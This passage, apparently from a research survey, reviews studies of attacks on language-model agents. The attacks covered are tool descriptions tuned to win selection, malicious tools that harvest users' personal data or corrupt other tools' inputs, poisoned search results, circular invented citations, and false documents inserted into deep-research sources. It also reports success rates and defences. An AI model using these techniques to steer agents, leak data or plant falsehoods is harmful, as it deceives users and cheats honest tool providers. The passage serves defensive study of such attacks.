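| A claim to be the most effective tool for the job | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Advice to call the tool whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Both of these | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| A claim of active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
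| A usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| A claim that OpenAI trusts the tool | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| A claim of 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| A longer description | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| A combination of the most effective edits | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The claim that a tool is superior is information, while the advice to call it is closer to an instruction. The claim increased calls more than the advice did on both models, so a provider can win most of the calls without anything resembling prompt injection. Vague claims of superiority also worked better than specific evidence of popularity, although a careful buyer would ideally give the evidence more weight.

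GPT-4.1 hardly responded to the size of the claimed user count. Claims of 10,000, 100,000 and 10 million users gave ratios of 1.25, 1.29 and 1.27. If the model were using the count as evidence of quality, a thousandfold increase should have had at least a small effect. It seems to slightly favour a tool described as popular, regardless of the number of users.

Faghih and colleagues then tried the edits on ten models from 2024 and 2025, most of them small. With the superiority and advice edits combined, correct usage averaged 82% for the edited copy and 7% for the original. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, never used the original correctly in that test. Claiming that OpenAI trusts the tool also affected o4-mini far more than GPT-4.1, with o4-mini correctly using the edited copy 76% of the time and the original 9%. ToolACE-2-8B, a small model trained for tool use, was less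 affected by the combined edits, at 65% for the edited copy and 19% for the original.

Adding more claims didn't always help. With o4-mini, the combined edit led the original by only 45% to 38%, even though it included the sentence that had won every call when used alone. A provider can't assume a description that works on one model will work on another.

Because the two copies do exactly the same thing, an expected-utility maximiser that gave the claim even slight credence would choose the edited copy every time. A ratio of 7 therefore doesn't mean that the model believed the claim strongly. We also can't infer from it how much worse a tool could be and still be chosen because of its description.

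### Letting a language model write the description

The Maryland edits used fixed sentences. A provider can also have a language model write a description, measure how often agents select the tool, and ask for a better version. Three research groups have automated this process, with different assumptions about what the provider can see.

#### ToolTweak

Sneh and colleagues consider a legitimate provider on a tool marketplace who can change a tool's name and description but not its parameters. The provider can see the competing tools, a sample of users' requests and statistics on how often agents call each tool, but may not know which language model the agents use. In each of ten rounds, an attacking model proposes a new name and description based on the earlier results.

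The tools were real functions from a public marketplace, in ten groups of five that could do similar work, such as weather forecasting or email validation. An agent choosing at random would therefore select each tool about 20% of the time. The table gives the average percentage of 100 requests for which the agent selected the promoted tool. The fixed text is a shortened version of the Maryland group's combined edit, and the last two columns give the results when a model first rewrote the descriptions in neutral language.

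| Agent's model | No attack | ToolTweak | Fixed text | ToolTweak, rewritten | Fixed text, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 | 48.6 | 30.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 63.3 | 37.5 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 89.5 | 32.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9 | 48.7 | 56.1 | 30.1 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 | 45.9 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 34.0 | 38.1 | 27.2 | 20.4 |

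The often-quoted rise from about 20% to 81% is for DeepSeek Chat alone. The ToolTweak figures also take the best of the ten rounds for each tool, which slightly overstates the method's effect. The fixed text, which needs no search, did better on five of the six models. But the search's descriptions survive rewriting better, probably because the search works the bias into the factual content, where a neutral paraphrase may keep it. The rewriting also left the tools' names unchanged. When the attacking model could practise against an agent that used this defence, it recovered part of the loss, reaching 59.7% on DeepSeek Chat and 67.9% on gpt-oss-20B.

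Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. A provider who could see neither the requests nor the competing tools still reached about 60%, compared to about 80% for one with full knowledge. Descriptions written by one model also worked on others, but the result depended mainly on the agent's model. DeepSeek Chat selected the promoted tool about 60% of the time regardless of which model wrote the description, while Gemini and Llama typically selected it 20 to 40% of the time. In a few runs, Gemini, as the attacker, failed to improve its tool's position and instead copied a competitor's name, which the interface rejected as a duplicate.

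Sneh and colleagues also tried to screen out manipulated descriptions by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. These descriptions were on average less surprising than the originals, and the two ranges overlapped almost completely. A simple perplexity threshold therefore fails to separate them, although the paper's abstract lists perplexity filtering among the defences that reduce bias. Combining perplexity with length separated the two better, but Sneh and colleagues left a full test of such a filter to later work.

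#### The Attractive Metadata Attack

Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) promoted a malicious tool in *Attractive Metadata Attack*. The attacker publishes the tool on a third-party platform and writes its name, description and parameter list, but has no access to the agent's model or its operator's instructions. The agents worked through ten simulated scenarios, such as portfolio management, and held invented personal details that they were instructed not to disclose. The tool's parameter list included those details.

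When the attacker knew the agent's field and its usual tools, Gemma-3 27B, Llama-3.3 70B and Qwen-2.5 32B called the malicious tool in about 95% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 81%. The agents gave the tool nearly all the personal details the attacker wanted. The three open models still completed at least 97% of their tasks, so a user who checked only the finished work would not have noticed the attack.

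The baseline in the study was a description that a language model wrote on request, without the repeated search. It already succeeded in 72 to 90% of cases, so the search added only 4 to 12 percentage points. Knowledge of the task mattered more for some models. Without it, the optimised attack still succeeded in 83% of cases on Gemma and 77% on Llama, but its success rate fell to 39% on Qwen and 23% on GPT-4o-mini.

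Mo and colleagues tested two defences based on prompts. One rewrites the user's request to remove injected instructions. It changed the informed attack's success rate by about 5 points at most, and sometimes increased it, unsurprisingly, since the false information is in the tool's description, which this defence doesn't change. The other warns the agent to refuse suspicious tools. It lowered the informed attack's success rate by less than 7 points on every model, but lowered the uninformed attack's by 19 to 22 points on Gemma and Llama. With calls routed through MCP, the informed attack still succeeded 81 to 88% of the time.

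#### Spoofing the Toolbox

Dai and colleagues assume the attacker has the least access. The attacker can't query the target agent or see its requests, instructions or exact list of tools. It copies a public tool, then improves the copy's description offline against a stand-in agent (Llama-3.3-70B). The search favors descriptions that read naturally and get the agent to choose the copy. When a description fails, the search revises it differently depending on whether the agent chose the original tool, chose an unrelated tool, or was deterred from using any tool.

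The agent usually saw ten tools, including the original and its copy. On 144 tools from the official list of MCP servers, Llama-3.3-70B chose the copy for 88.65% of requests. With the same descriptions, GPT-5, which was not used in the search, chose the copy for 92.13% of requests, and Qwen3.8-27B, from a model family released in 2026, did so for 75.18%. The average across four unseen models and two sets of tools was 81.91%. Descriptions from the Attractive Metadata Attack averaged 64.72% in the same test, well below their success rates in the original study, which used a different task.

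If the agent recognises which kind of tool it needs and then picks at random between the original and an unedited copy, the copy should win a little under half the time. Two older methods in the comparison therefore probably achieved very little on average. Marking the description as important won 47.60% of the time, and rewriting it in an advertising style won 39.27%. The new method clearly did better than an unedited copy would, but its gain is perhaps 35 points rather than the full 82.

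Doubling the number of tools to 20 barely changed the average on unseen models, which was 80.40%. When three honest tools could each do the job, models still chose the copy 75.88% of the time. When an attacker published three copies, models chose one of them 95.03% of the time. A registry that lets one provider list many near-duplicates therefore makes the attack easier, whatever the descriptions contain.

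Five detectors used for screening flagged at most 4.25% of the new descriptions. They also missed nearly all descriptions from the two other methods that persuade without giving orders, but an LLM-based detector caught 85.3% of those from a method that tells the agent to choose the tool. When human readers ranked six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6), the honest one averaged 4.03 and the new attack's averaged 4.00. In the example Dai and colleagues print, the search added little more than an assurance of reliability and precision to an accurate summary of the tool, so someone reading only that text would probably find nothing to object to.

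### False claims by sellers in a simulated market

Agents also buy services, using businesses' descriptions rather than tool descriptions. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft, with partners at Arizona State University, built a simulated market in which language-model agents acted for customers and for invented Mexican restaurants and building contractors. A buyer's agent searched the listings, exchanged messages with sellers, received offers and paid.

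The utility was the customer's value for having the request met, minus the price. That value was twice the average price of the items if the purchase met every requirement, and 0 if it didn't. If meals average $20, buying a suitable one for $18 gives a utility of 40 − 18 = 22, and buying an unsuitable one for $18 gives −18.

Sellers added false claims to their descriptions, including invented awards, certificates, reviews and customer numbers, and scare stories about competitors' hygiene. Awards and customer numbers don't appear in the utility formula. A buyer following its instructions to meet all the requirements at the lowest price should have ignored these claims even if it believed them.

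Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also fairly stable, and their payments to the dishonest seller typically averaged under 1 out of a possible 3. GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B paid dishonest sellers more, and false credentials and popularity claims worked especially well on the last two. Bansal and colleagues tested prompt injection separately, and it often redirected every payment on these weaker models. Their stronger injection also contained false reports about competitors, which may explain part of its effect.

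GPT-4.1's resistance is surprising given the Maryland results, where adding one sentence to a tool's description got it over seven times as many calls as an otherwise identical tool. This is probably because the buyer could ask each seller about prices and amenities before paying, while the Maryland agent had only the descriptions to tell the two tools apart.

Questions help only if the agent asks them, and most of the models contacted a small fraction of the businesses their search returned. They chose which ones to contact after seeing only names and descriptions. Every model also accepted the first offer it received 60 to 100% of the time, so a seller whose description attracts an early enquiry may never have to compete on price.

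### Where advertising ends and deception begins

Most of this could be seen as ordinary marketing. Sneh and colleagues compare the milder cases to search engine optimisation, which means writing web pages so that search engines rank them higher. Faghih and colleagues note that the same edits can also help honest developers promote their tools. Some of these edits are clearly good practice. MCP's guidance recommends usage examples in descriptions, and an agent that prefers a documented tool is behaving sensibly.

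The calculation suggests that a description is informative if it moves the agent's belief about an outcome towards the truth, and deceptive if it moves that belief away from the truth in a way the provider could have foreseen. A statement that someone maintains a tool is therefore informative if true, but deceptive if the tool has been abandoned. A claim to be the most effective tool is harder to classify. People usually discount such claims because they expect sellers to make them, so the claim may not change their beliefs much. The models in the Maryland tests didn't discount such claims enough, so the same words could mislead an agent without misleading its user.

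Nobody can therefore tell whether a description exaggerates just by reading it. Faghih and colleagues point out that current protocols do nothing to tie a tool's description to what the tool does, so a model cannot check the claim when it chooses a tool. The detectors that Dai and colleagues tested could not check such claims either.

The objection is stronger when it concerns harm. An agent that selects a promoted tool loses only the difference in value between that tool and the alternative, which is zero when the tools are identical. With the most effective single sentence added to one description, GPT-4.1 still handled 78.9% of the Maryland requests correctly, compared with 81.0% when both descriptions were the same. The competing provider is harmed because its equally good tool goes unused and, where agents pay per call, it loses the payment. In *ToolTweak* and *Spoofing the Toolbox*,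 "attack success" means only that the agent selected the tool. Dai and colleagues built no malicious tool and uploaded none to the open platforms they name as possible targets, so their success rates describe what would happen in a registry only if providers there behaved like the simulated attacker. Mo and colleagues did measure damage, but the leaked personal details belonged to invented users.

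The case that matters most for expected utility is a tool that is simply worse than its description, which falls between the harmless copy and the tool that steals data. To find out how much a description can compensate for, an experimenter would have to keep it fixed and lower the tool's real success rate or raise its price until the agent, given some honest evidence of both, stopped choosing it. The tool's disadvantage in expected utility at that point would show how large a decision margin the description can overcome. The Maryland design could be adapted for this by making one of the two copies fail at a known rate and giving the agent a record of past calls.

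## Tool results that report false outcomes

A tool description influences an agent before it calls the tool. After the call, the agent normally treats the tool's result as an observation of the world. If the result is false, the agent may update its beliefs about outcomes correctly and still choose the wrong option.

### How much one false result changes a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. In terms of odds, it is

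odds after the result = odds before × P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

In the three-option example, tool A succeeds 90% of the time. Suppose it fails only when its server is down, so the agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the server is up. The agent calls a status checker, which falsely reports an outage. Let *r* be the agent's probability that the checker is right, whether the server is up or down. After the report, the agent multiplies its odds that the server is up by (1 − r)/r.

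| Assumed reliability *r* | Belief that A will work | Expected utility of A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 7.0 | A |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 5.9 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 4.9 | Ask the user |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 3.0 | Ask the user |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | −1.2 | Ask the user |

The choice changes when *r* exceeds about 0.79, and the agent then loses 2 in expected utility. A checker with *r* at 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, so the agent should ignore it. If *r* is below 0.5, a report of an outage should make the agent more confident that A works.

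The agent's figure for *r* should account for the chance of tampering as well as honest error. Suppose the checker is 99% accurate when honest, but the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that an adversary controls it and always reports an outage. An outage report then lowers the agent's belief in A only to about 0.50, as if the checker were honest and 90% accurate. The agent would stay with A only if it thought the chance of tampering was at least about one in four.

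Repeated false reports can also mislead an agent. With *r* at 0.7, one false report doesn't change the agent's choice. If the agent treated a second report as independent of the first, its belief would fall to 0.62 and it would ask the user. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) derives the correct update when a source's reliability is uncertain. Several reports from one source are not independent, and a report that only relays an earlier one should not change the agent's belief.

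The more reliable the agent assumes the checker is, the less it expects to gain from a second check. Suppose it can run a perfect check of the server before it decides. With *r* at 0.8, it expects the check to gain it 2.1 in expected utility, but with *r* at 0.99 it expects only 0.25. The real gain is 2.7 in both cases, because the false report carried no information about the server, which is still up 90% of the time.

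### Whether models take reliability into account

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) compared models' updates with those Bayes' rule prescribes. They gave small Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM models four-option multiple-choice questions and a hint that someone thought a particular answer was right. If a source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random, the hint should add log(3r/(1 − r)) to the log-odds of the suggested answer. This amount is zero when *r* is 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, and negative when *r* is lower.

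On average, hints shifted the log-odds by a roughly constant amount whether the model was initially doubtful or fairly sure, as Bayes' rule predicts for a source of fixed reliability. But the amount was wrong for the source's stated reliability, since Qwen and Gemma moved substantially towards the suggested answer even when the prompt said the source was right 25% of the time, or never. A hint attributed to the user's dog moved the models about as much as one attributed to a friend.

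Larger models also respond weakly to stated reliability. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models falsified web search results with reliability scores attached and told them to take the scores into account. Six models used the false answer 71.5% of the time on average when the score was 0.10 and 73.7% when it was 0.95. Using a source rated 0.10 might sometimes be reasonable, because when a question has thousands of possible answers, even a poor source is better than a random guess. But the two rates should differ by far more than two percentage points. Models seem to rely on their own estimate of how far to trust a search result, and the score barely changes it.

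### Poisoned search results

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test harness called POTEMKIN that intercepts an agent's tool calls and alters the results. Their adversary, a "man-in-the-tool", can change results but has no access to the model's weights, instructions or internal state. They think an adversary can most easily get into this position where agents find third-party tools through their descriptions, or search databases that accept outside contributions. Closed systems with a fixed set of interfaces are harder to attack.

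The experiments covered more than 11,000 tasks in total, with agents built from five 2024 models and up to ten tool calls per task. Gemini 2.5 models wrote the false material, so no agent read text written by its own model.

In the first experiment, agents searched for evidence on 150 claims from a fact-checking dataset and gave a verdict on each. The harness made 1, 3 or 5 of every 10 retrieved passages false. The table gives the drift rate, the percentage of verdicts that were wrong, at each level of contamination.

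| Agent's model | No attack | 10% false | 30% false | 50% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0 | 29.3 | 43.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.4 | 33.3 | 58.7 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 37.3 | 54.7 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7 | 34.7 | 50.7 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.8 | 71.1 | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| All five | 7.9 | 40.2 | 55.8 | 57.9 |

The drift rate excludes runs in which the agent gave no verdict. If an agent abstains in 40 runs out of 100 and is wrong in 30 of the other 60, its drift rate is 50%, although it gave a wrong verdict in only 30% of all runs. Zhan and colleagues chose this measure because an agent that recognises its uncertainty has not adopted the falsehood. This works for measuring belief, but an operator also needs to know how often the agent abstained, because an attack that makes an agent give up also does damage. The rate also includes errors the agent would have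 made without an attack, so it needs to be compared with the no-attack column.

One false passage in ten raised the overall rate by 32 percentage points, and four more raised it by only another 18. An adversary therefore doesn't need to control most of the search results.

Zhan and colleagues also varied how the false passages were written. A plain news-agency style misled all five models most, though the researchers had expected formal prose full of citations to do so. The average drift rate was 54.8% for the news-agency style, 42.4% for the formal style and 36.9% for hedged rumour. They suggest training has taught models to distrust openly persuasive text and accept neutral-sounding facts, but they did not test that explanation.

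Another test used pairs of claims that differed only in how confidently they were worded. Agents rejected 14.5% of true claims with hedged wording ("results suggest") and 6.8% with confident wording ("results prove"). Hedging made much less difference on false claims, where agents misjudged 43.1% of hedged claims and 45.7% of confident ones. If this result holds, an adversary could get an agent to reject a true claim by adding a few cautious words. But judging by the percentages, each model saw only about 15 true claims of each kind, so the difference is probably about ten errors against five in total. The increase came entirely from Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o and Claude showed no difference, and Qwen did slightly better on the hedged true claims.

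### Invented references

In the second POTEMKIN experiment, Zhan and colleagues asked agents to review the literature on a topic by following references between papers. The agents worked in a copy of a real citation database with 9,878 papers, to which the researchers had added invented papers that cited one another in circles. An agent counted as entering the trap if it retrieved at least one invented paper.

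GPT-4o entered the circle of invented papers in 94.6% of runs, Qwen2.5 in 96.1%, DeepSeek-V3 in 74.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3% and Llama-3 in 5.6%. Once inside, the first four models spent 45% to 73% of their steps through the database on invented papers. The length of the circle made little difference, but convincing fakes caught agents in 55.4% of runs, compared with 26.4% for fakes with invented venues and obvious anomalies.

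Llama-3's low rate of 5.6% isn't evidence of robustness, because it hardly used its tools. It both retrieved a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those 8, though eight runs are too few to estimate a rate. Counting only runs that meet the same standard also raises Claude's rate, from 25.3% to 50.9%. These conditional rates may be somewhat too high, since a run may qualify by retrieving an invented paper and following its references.

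Agents looped repeatedly in only 0.9% of the paper's 2,308 runs, although its abstract describes them collapsing into infinite loops. In 30.6% of runs they completed one loop and then stopped or ran out of steps, and in 27.0% they accepted an invented paper as genuine without looping. In the remaining 41.5% they never entered the trap. The usual harm was therefore a wasted search or a fictitious paper in the review. False errors and false progress reports can similarly waste an agent's effort.

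Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false content and resisting navigational traps are independent abilities. They trained a statistical model to predict in which runs one attack would succeed, and it did little better than chance on the other attack. This shows that different features make the two attacks work, but not that an agent's strength against one is unrelated to its strength against the other. Among the four models that used their tools, Claude resisted both attacks best and Qwen resisted both worst.

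### Misleading documents in research reports

Deep-research systems search repeatedly over a long task and then write a report. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, inserted false documents among the sources available to two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each system with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. For each of 100 research tasks, they invented one false conclusion, such as a feature that a chemistry program doesn't have. They counted the reports that presented the false conclusion as their own finding.

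No report adopted the false conclusion without the false documents. With one false document available, 54.7% did, and with three, 61.0% did. A document's position in the search results had little effect, but timing had a much larger one. When false documents appeared in the first search, 40.5% of reports adopted the conclusion, compared with 85.5% when the documents arrived just before writing began. Later research can apparently displace an early falsehood.

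Each false document was used only after five models with web search, including the three that ran the research systems, had all classified it as misleading. Those three models therefore built reports on falsehoods they could recognise when asked directly. They may not have checked whether the documents were misleading during a long task.

Documents in the style of a research paper misled most often, at 61.0%, followed by blogs at 53.0%, news articles at 44.0% and social media posts at 37.5%. In POTEMKIN, plain news prose was more effective than the formal style, but those agents were judging short claims from search passages, while these systems were looking for research findings, for which a paper is the natural source. The paper-style documents also differed from the others in structure and information density. Neither result supports a general rule about which style is most persuasive.

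Zhu and colleagues measured separately how often an agent retrieves a false document and how often it then adopts the document's conclusion. With WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro retrieved a false document in 72% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76% of those, or 55% overall. Qwen3.5 retrieved one in 98% of tasks but adopted its conclusion in only about half of those, or 50% overall. Intern-S1-Pro's overall rate depends partly on how it searches, so a document that is easier to find could raise it.

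Zhu and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research. It adopted the false content in 27% of its reports when given one false document and in 54% when given three. It was much more sensitive than the open systems to the apparent standing of the source, and its adoption rate fell from 54% for prestigious institutions to 8% for obscure ones. The researchers had to supply the documents as local files, which may have made them look like material the user had chosen.

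One defence tested on DeerFlow adds an instruction before the research begins, telling the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources support it. The other sends the finished report to a second agent, which searches for evidence on each important claim and corrects or removes any that fail this check. Without a defence, adoption was 60–76%, depending on the model. The instruction reduced it to 37–57%, and the second agent reduced it to 20–58%.

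Using both defences brought the lowest rate down to 15%, but with Intern-S1-Pro the rate was 62%, higher than with either defence alone. The second agent ran on the same model and searched the same contaminated sources, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation.

### Corrupted calculations

A wrong calculation should be easier to catch than a false document, because a capable model can often redo the calculation. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 math problems and secretly replaced at most one tool result per problem with a plausible wrong one, such as only one root of an equation that has two. They told the models to use the tools instead of working by hand.

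The models worked under four conditions. One had no checking step. Another required the model to reconsider its reasoning, tool use and answer before submitting. Checking was optional in the other two. In one of these, the model could ask a fresh copy of itself to review a result. In the other, it could call a verifier that used a different mathematical method, such as substituting a root back into the equation. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers when the model had received a false result.

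| Arrangement | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No checking step | 72.4 | 81.5 |
| Required reconsideration | 100 | 100 |
| Optional review by a fresh copy | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| Optional check by another method | 79.3 | 84.6 |

Both models answered every graded problem correctly when there were no false results and no checking step. The optional verifiers barely helped because the models seldom used them. They called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 problems with a false result and the other verifier in 19 of 55. They answered correctly in 25 of those 26 cases, but Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi warn that the models may have called a verifier mainly when the error was already easy to see. The pattern also fits the calculation above, where an agent that trusts its tool has little reason to run a check.

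The experiment's design may partly explain the perfect score for required reconsideration. The tool gave only one false result, and in 11 of the 55 problems the model repeated the same call and received the true value. A tool that kept returning false results would have given the wrong value again. The problems were also simple enough to solve without tools, and each figure is based on fewer than 30 problems. For Sonnet 5, the improvement from reconsideration fell just short of statistical significance.

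### How newer models compare

Zhan and colleagues repeated part of each POTEMKIN experiment on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5. When half the passages were false, the average drift rate was 42.5%, compared with 58.4% for the five older models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best at 26.3%. The newer models entered the citation trap in 72.7% of runs, the same as the average for the four older models that used their tools. They wasted fewer steps, though, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each used under 20% of their steps on invented papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered the trap in 58.0% of runs, up from 25.3% for its predecessor, while GPT-5.2 entered in 51.1%, clearly less often than GPT-4o.

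Yang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 14 models with three kinds of tool. They replaced the relevant part of each tool result with a plausible falsehood and measured how often the falsehood appeared in the final answer. On average, it appeared in 68.0% of answers for web search, 40.1% for summaries written by another agent and 35.5% for a program that runs code. Gemini 3.7 Flash was among the most resistant, at 41.1% for search and 8.3% for code, while GPT-5.4-nano reached 83.4% and 60.4%. On a smaller set of search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each used the false answer about half the time.

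It is reasonable for an agent to believe a search result when it doesn't know the answer, so Yang and colleagues also did a separate count of only the questions that a model had answered correctly without tools. False search results replaced the right answer in 56.4% of these cases on average, and in 33.3 to 40.0% for the four models in the smaller test. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without tools, but several changed their answer to Albert II after receiving false search results.

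Not all of these errors come from an agent believing a false result and then reasoning correctly from it. When two Qwen reasoning models submitted a false result from the code tool, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64 to 73%. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of answers that contained a falsehood included a warning to the user. In a comparison of six models, 40.2% of answers used a wrong number when the code tool returned it, but only 1.8% did when the user supplied the same output. The prompt told models to use the tool, so they may have been following that instruction even though their own estimate was better. For search results, it made almost no difference whether the tool or the user supplied them.

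*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, the most recent model in these studies, on one artificial task in which it had to name the colour code assigned to an item or abstain. When a tool record gave a wrong code, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. When the record was marked as unchecked, the model still adopted wrong codes in 15 of 24 trials, but it accepted correct ones in only 3 of 12, down from 11 of 12. The record was the only evidence available, so accepting it was not obviously a mistake.

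In a separate run, Bronder gave Opus 5 a reliable checking tool. The model used it in all 144 conversations and never adopted a wrong code. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 rarely called their optional verifiers, but they had a different task and Bronder's prompt invited checking, so the comparison doesn't establish that newer models check more.

### When relying on a tool stops paying

Language models invent facts less often when they defer to outside sources, but this also makes them vulnerable to false results. Zhan and colleagues call this the grounding paradox. To weigh the benefit against the risk, we need to know how an agent performs with true results, with false results and with none.

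*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared true, missing and false search results on HotpotQA, keeping the prompt and available actions the same. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o both did much worse when every search returned the wrong passages than when they had no results. Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score was 44.8 with true results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with false ones. GPT-4o's scores were 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8, respectively.

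On these figures, if a fraction *f* of tasks have false results throughout and the rest have true ones, searching raises Qwen's expected score as long as 44.8(1 − f) + 4.7f is above 22.3, which means *f* below 56%. For GPT-4o the limit is 21%. The stronger model answers more questions correctly without searching, so true results raise its score less and false ones can lower it more. Both models date from 2024, and GPT-4o answered only 100 questions, but the same reasoning applies to any agent with substantial knowledge of its own. When early results were false but later ones were true, Qwen recovered to 39.1, well above its score without search.

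Making an agent more suspicious of tool results can protect it from false ones but also make it less able to complete tasks with honest tools. In POTEMKIN, a prompt telling agents to scrutinise tool results cut the success of poisoned passages from 41% to 14% and stopped the citation traps entirely. It also reduced the share of tasks completed with honest tools from 83% to 54%. The prompts that Yang and colleagues tried on six models had smaller benefits and drawbacks. Asking models to compare search results with what they already knew reduced use of false answers from 75.4% to 67.6%, but lowered accuracy with true results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Asking them to resolve conflicts with further tool calls reduced use of false answers only to 70.0%, but did not lower accuracy. In that experiment, further searches kept returning the same false answer, so extra calls could not give the models the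 accurate evidence that let Qwen recover.

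## False claims about intermediate steps

An agent often takes an action that is worth nothing by itself. It looks up a product code or converts an address to another format because a later action depends on the result. Such an action is an intermediate step, and its value comes from what the agent can do afterwards:

EU(step) = Σ P(s′ | step) × V(s′) − cost(step)

Here s′ is a situation the step might lead to, and V(s′) is the expected utility of the best action available there. The agent has to predict both. A useless step that comes before a successful one looks as though it helped.

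An adversary can falsely tell the agent that a step is required or has failed, that an option is unavailable, or that the task is unfinished. These claims don't have to mention the agent's goal or exaggerate the final result.

### An option reported as unavailable

In the three-option example, a false report that tool A is offline makes the agent ask the user and lose 2. B's operator gains nothing from this unless it also overstates B's success rate. Once the agent believes A is offline, B only has to look better than asking the user, so any claimed rate above 0.6 is enough, whereas it would have to exceed 0.8 if A were available.

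| What the agent believes | Tool A | Tool B | Ask the user | Choice | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is offline | Not considered | 4 | 5 | Ask the user | 2 |
| B succeeds 65% of the time | 7 | 5.5 | 5 | A | 0 |
| Both | Not considered | 5.5 | 5 | B | 3 |

A false report of an outage rules out option A no matter how large A's advantage is, but only if the agent drops A outright instead of treating the report as evidence that may be wrong. A lie about A's success rate, by contrast, has to be large enough to erase that advantage. Once the agent drops A, it also never makes the call that would show the report was false.

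### A step presented as necessary

Suppose the provider of a helper tool, which costs 0.5, claims that tool A often fails unless the helper prepares its input. If the agent believes that A succeeds only 60% of the time alone and 90% with the helper, it values A alone at 4 and the pair at 9 − 2 − 0.5 = 6.5, so it uses both. If the helper does nothing, the agent loses only 0.5, and A succeeds 90% of the time, as the provider promised. But if the helper alters A's input so that A succeeds only 40% of the time, the pair is really worth 1.5 and the agent loses 5.5.

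In *Les Dissonances*, a paper for the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, Li, Cui and colleagues studied this kind of attack on agents built with LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular software frameworks. Developers often import tools for these agents in bundles, so a malicious tool can arrive among useful ones. It is described as preparing a popular tool's input or checking that tool's output, so the agent calls it just before or just after the popular tool. The malicious tool can then collect data from the rest of the task ("cross-tool harvesting" in the paper) or corrupt the popular tool's input or output ("cross-tool polluting").

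Attackers can exploit the input requirements of many ordinary tools. For example, a financial news tool in both frameworks needs a company's stock ticker instead of its name. Li and colleagues built a tool described as a ticker lookup, and an agent running on GPT-4o-mini used it even though the model could already give the news tool the right tickers, so the extra step had no value to the user. In one test, a corrupted ticker turned a request about Netflix into one about Nike.

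Li and colleagues wrote a program called Chord to measure how many tools are vulnerable to this. It takes a real tool, has GPT-4o write a malicious companion for it, and gives an agent tasks that need the real tool. They collected 281 tools and tested the 66 they could run without paid accounts or complicated set-up. Chord tried a companion before and after each tool, with five tasks in each position, and rewrote companion descriptions that did badly.

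The agent called the companion in the intended position at least once for 50 of the 66 tools, or 75%. The companion harvested data in tests of 48 tools (72%) and polluted data in tests of 45 (68%). The counts show that the last two percentages are shares of all 66 tools, although the paper's introduction presents them as shares of the 50 hijacked tools. The tested tools are ordinary ones that an attacker could exploit, and the study doesn't estimate how many malicious companions exist.

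One success in ten tries is a lenient threshold, since a companion that worked in only 13% of independent tries would meet it for about three quarters of tools. Most companions did much better. Among the vulnerable LangChain tools, the median hijacking rate was 100% for companions placed before the tool and 60% for those placed after it. For Llama-Index, the medians were 100% and 80%. Polluting was less reliable, succeeding in at least two of five tries for half of the tools vulnerable to it.

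The result also depended on the agent's model. With the LangChain companions, GPT-4o called the malicious tool first in 75.2% of tests, GPT-OSS-120B in 57.9% and Llama 4 Scout in 25.9%. The rates for calling it afterwards were 42.4%, 21.3% and 13.5%. Llama 4 Scout often misunderstood which tool depended on which, or called both at once. A false claim that one step helps another can only mislead a model that understands such dependencies. However, GPT-4o also wrote the companions' descriptions, which may have made them more persuasive to GPT-4o.

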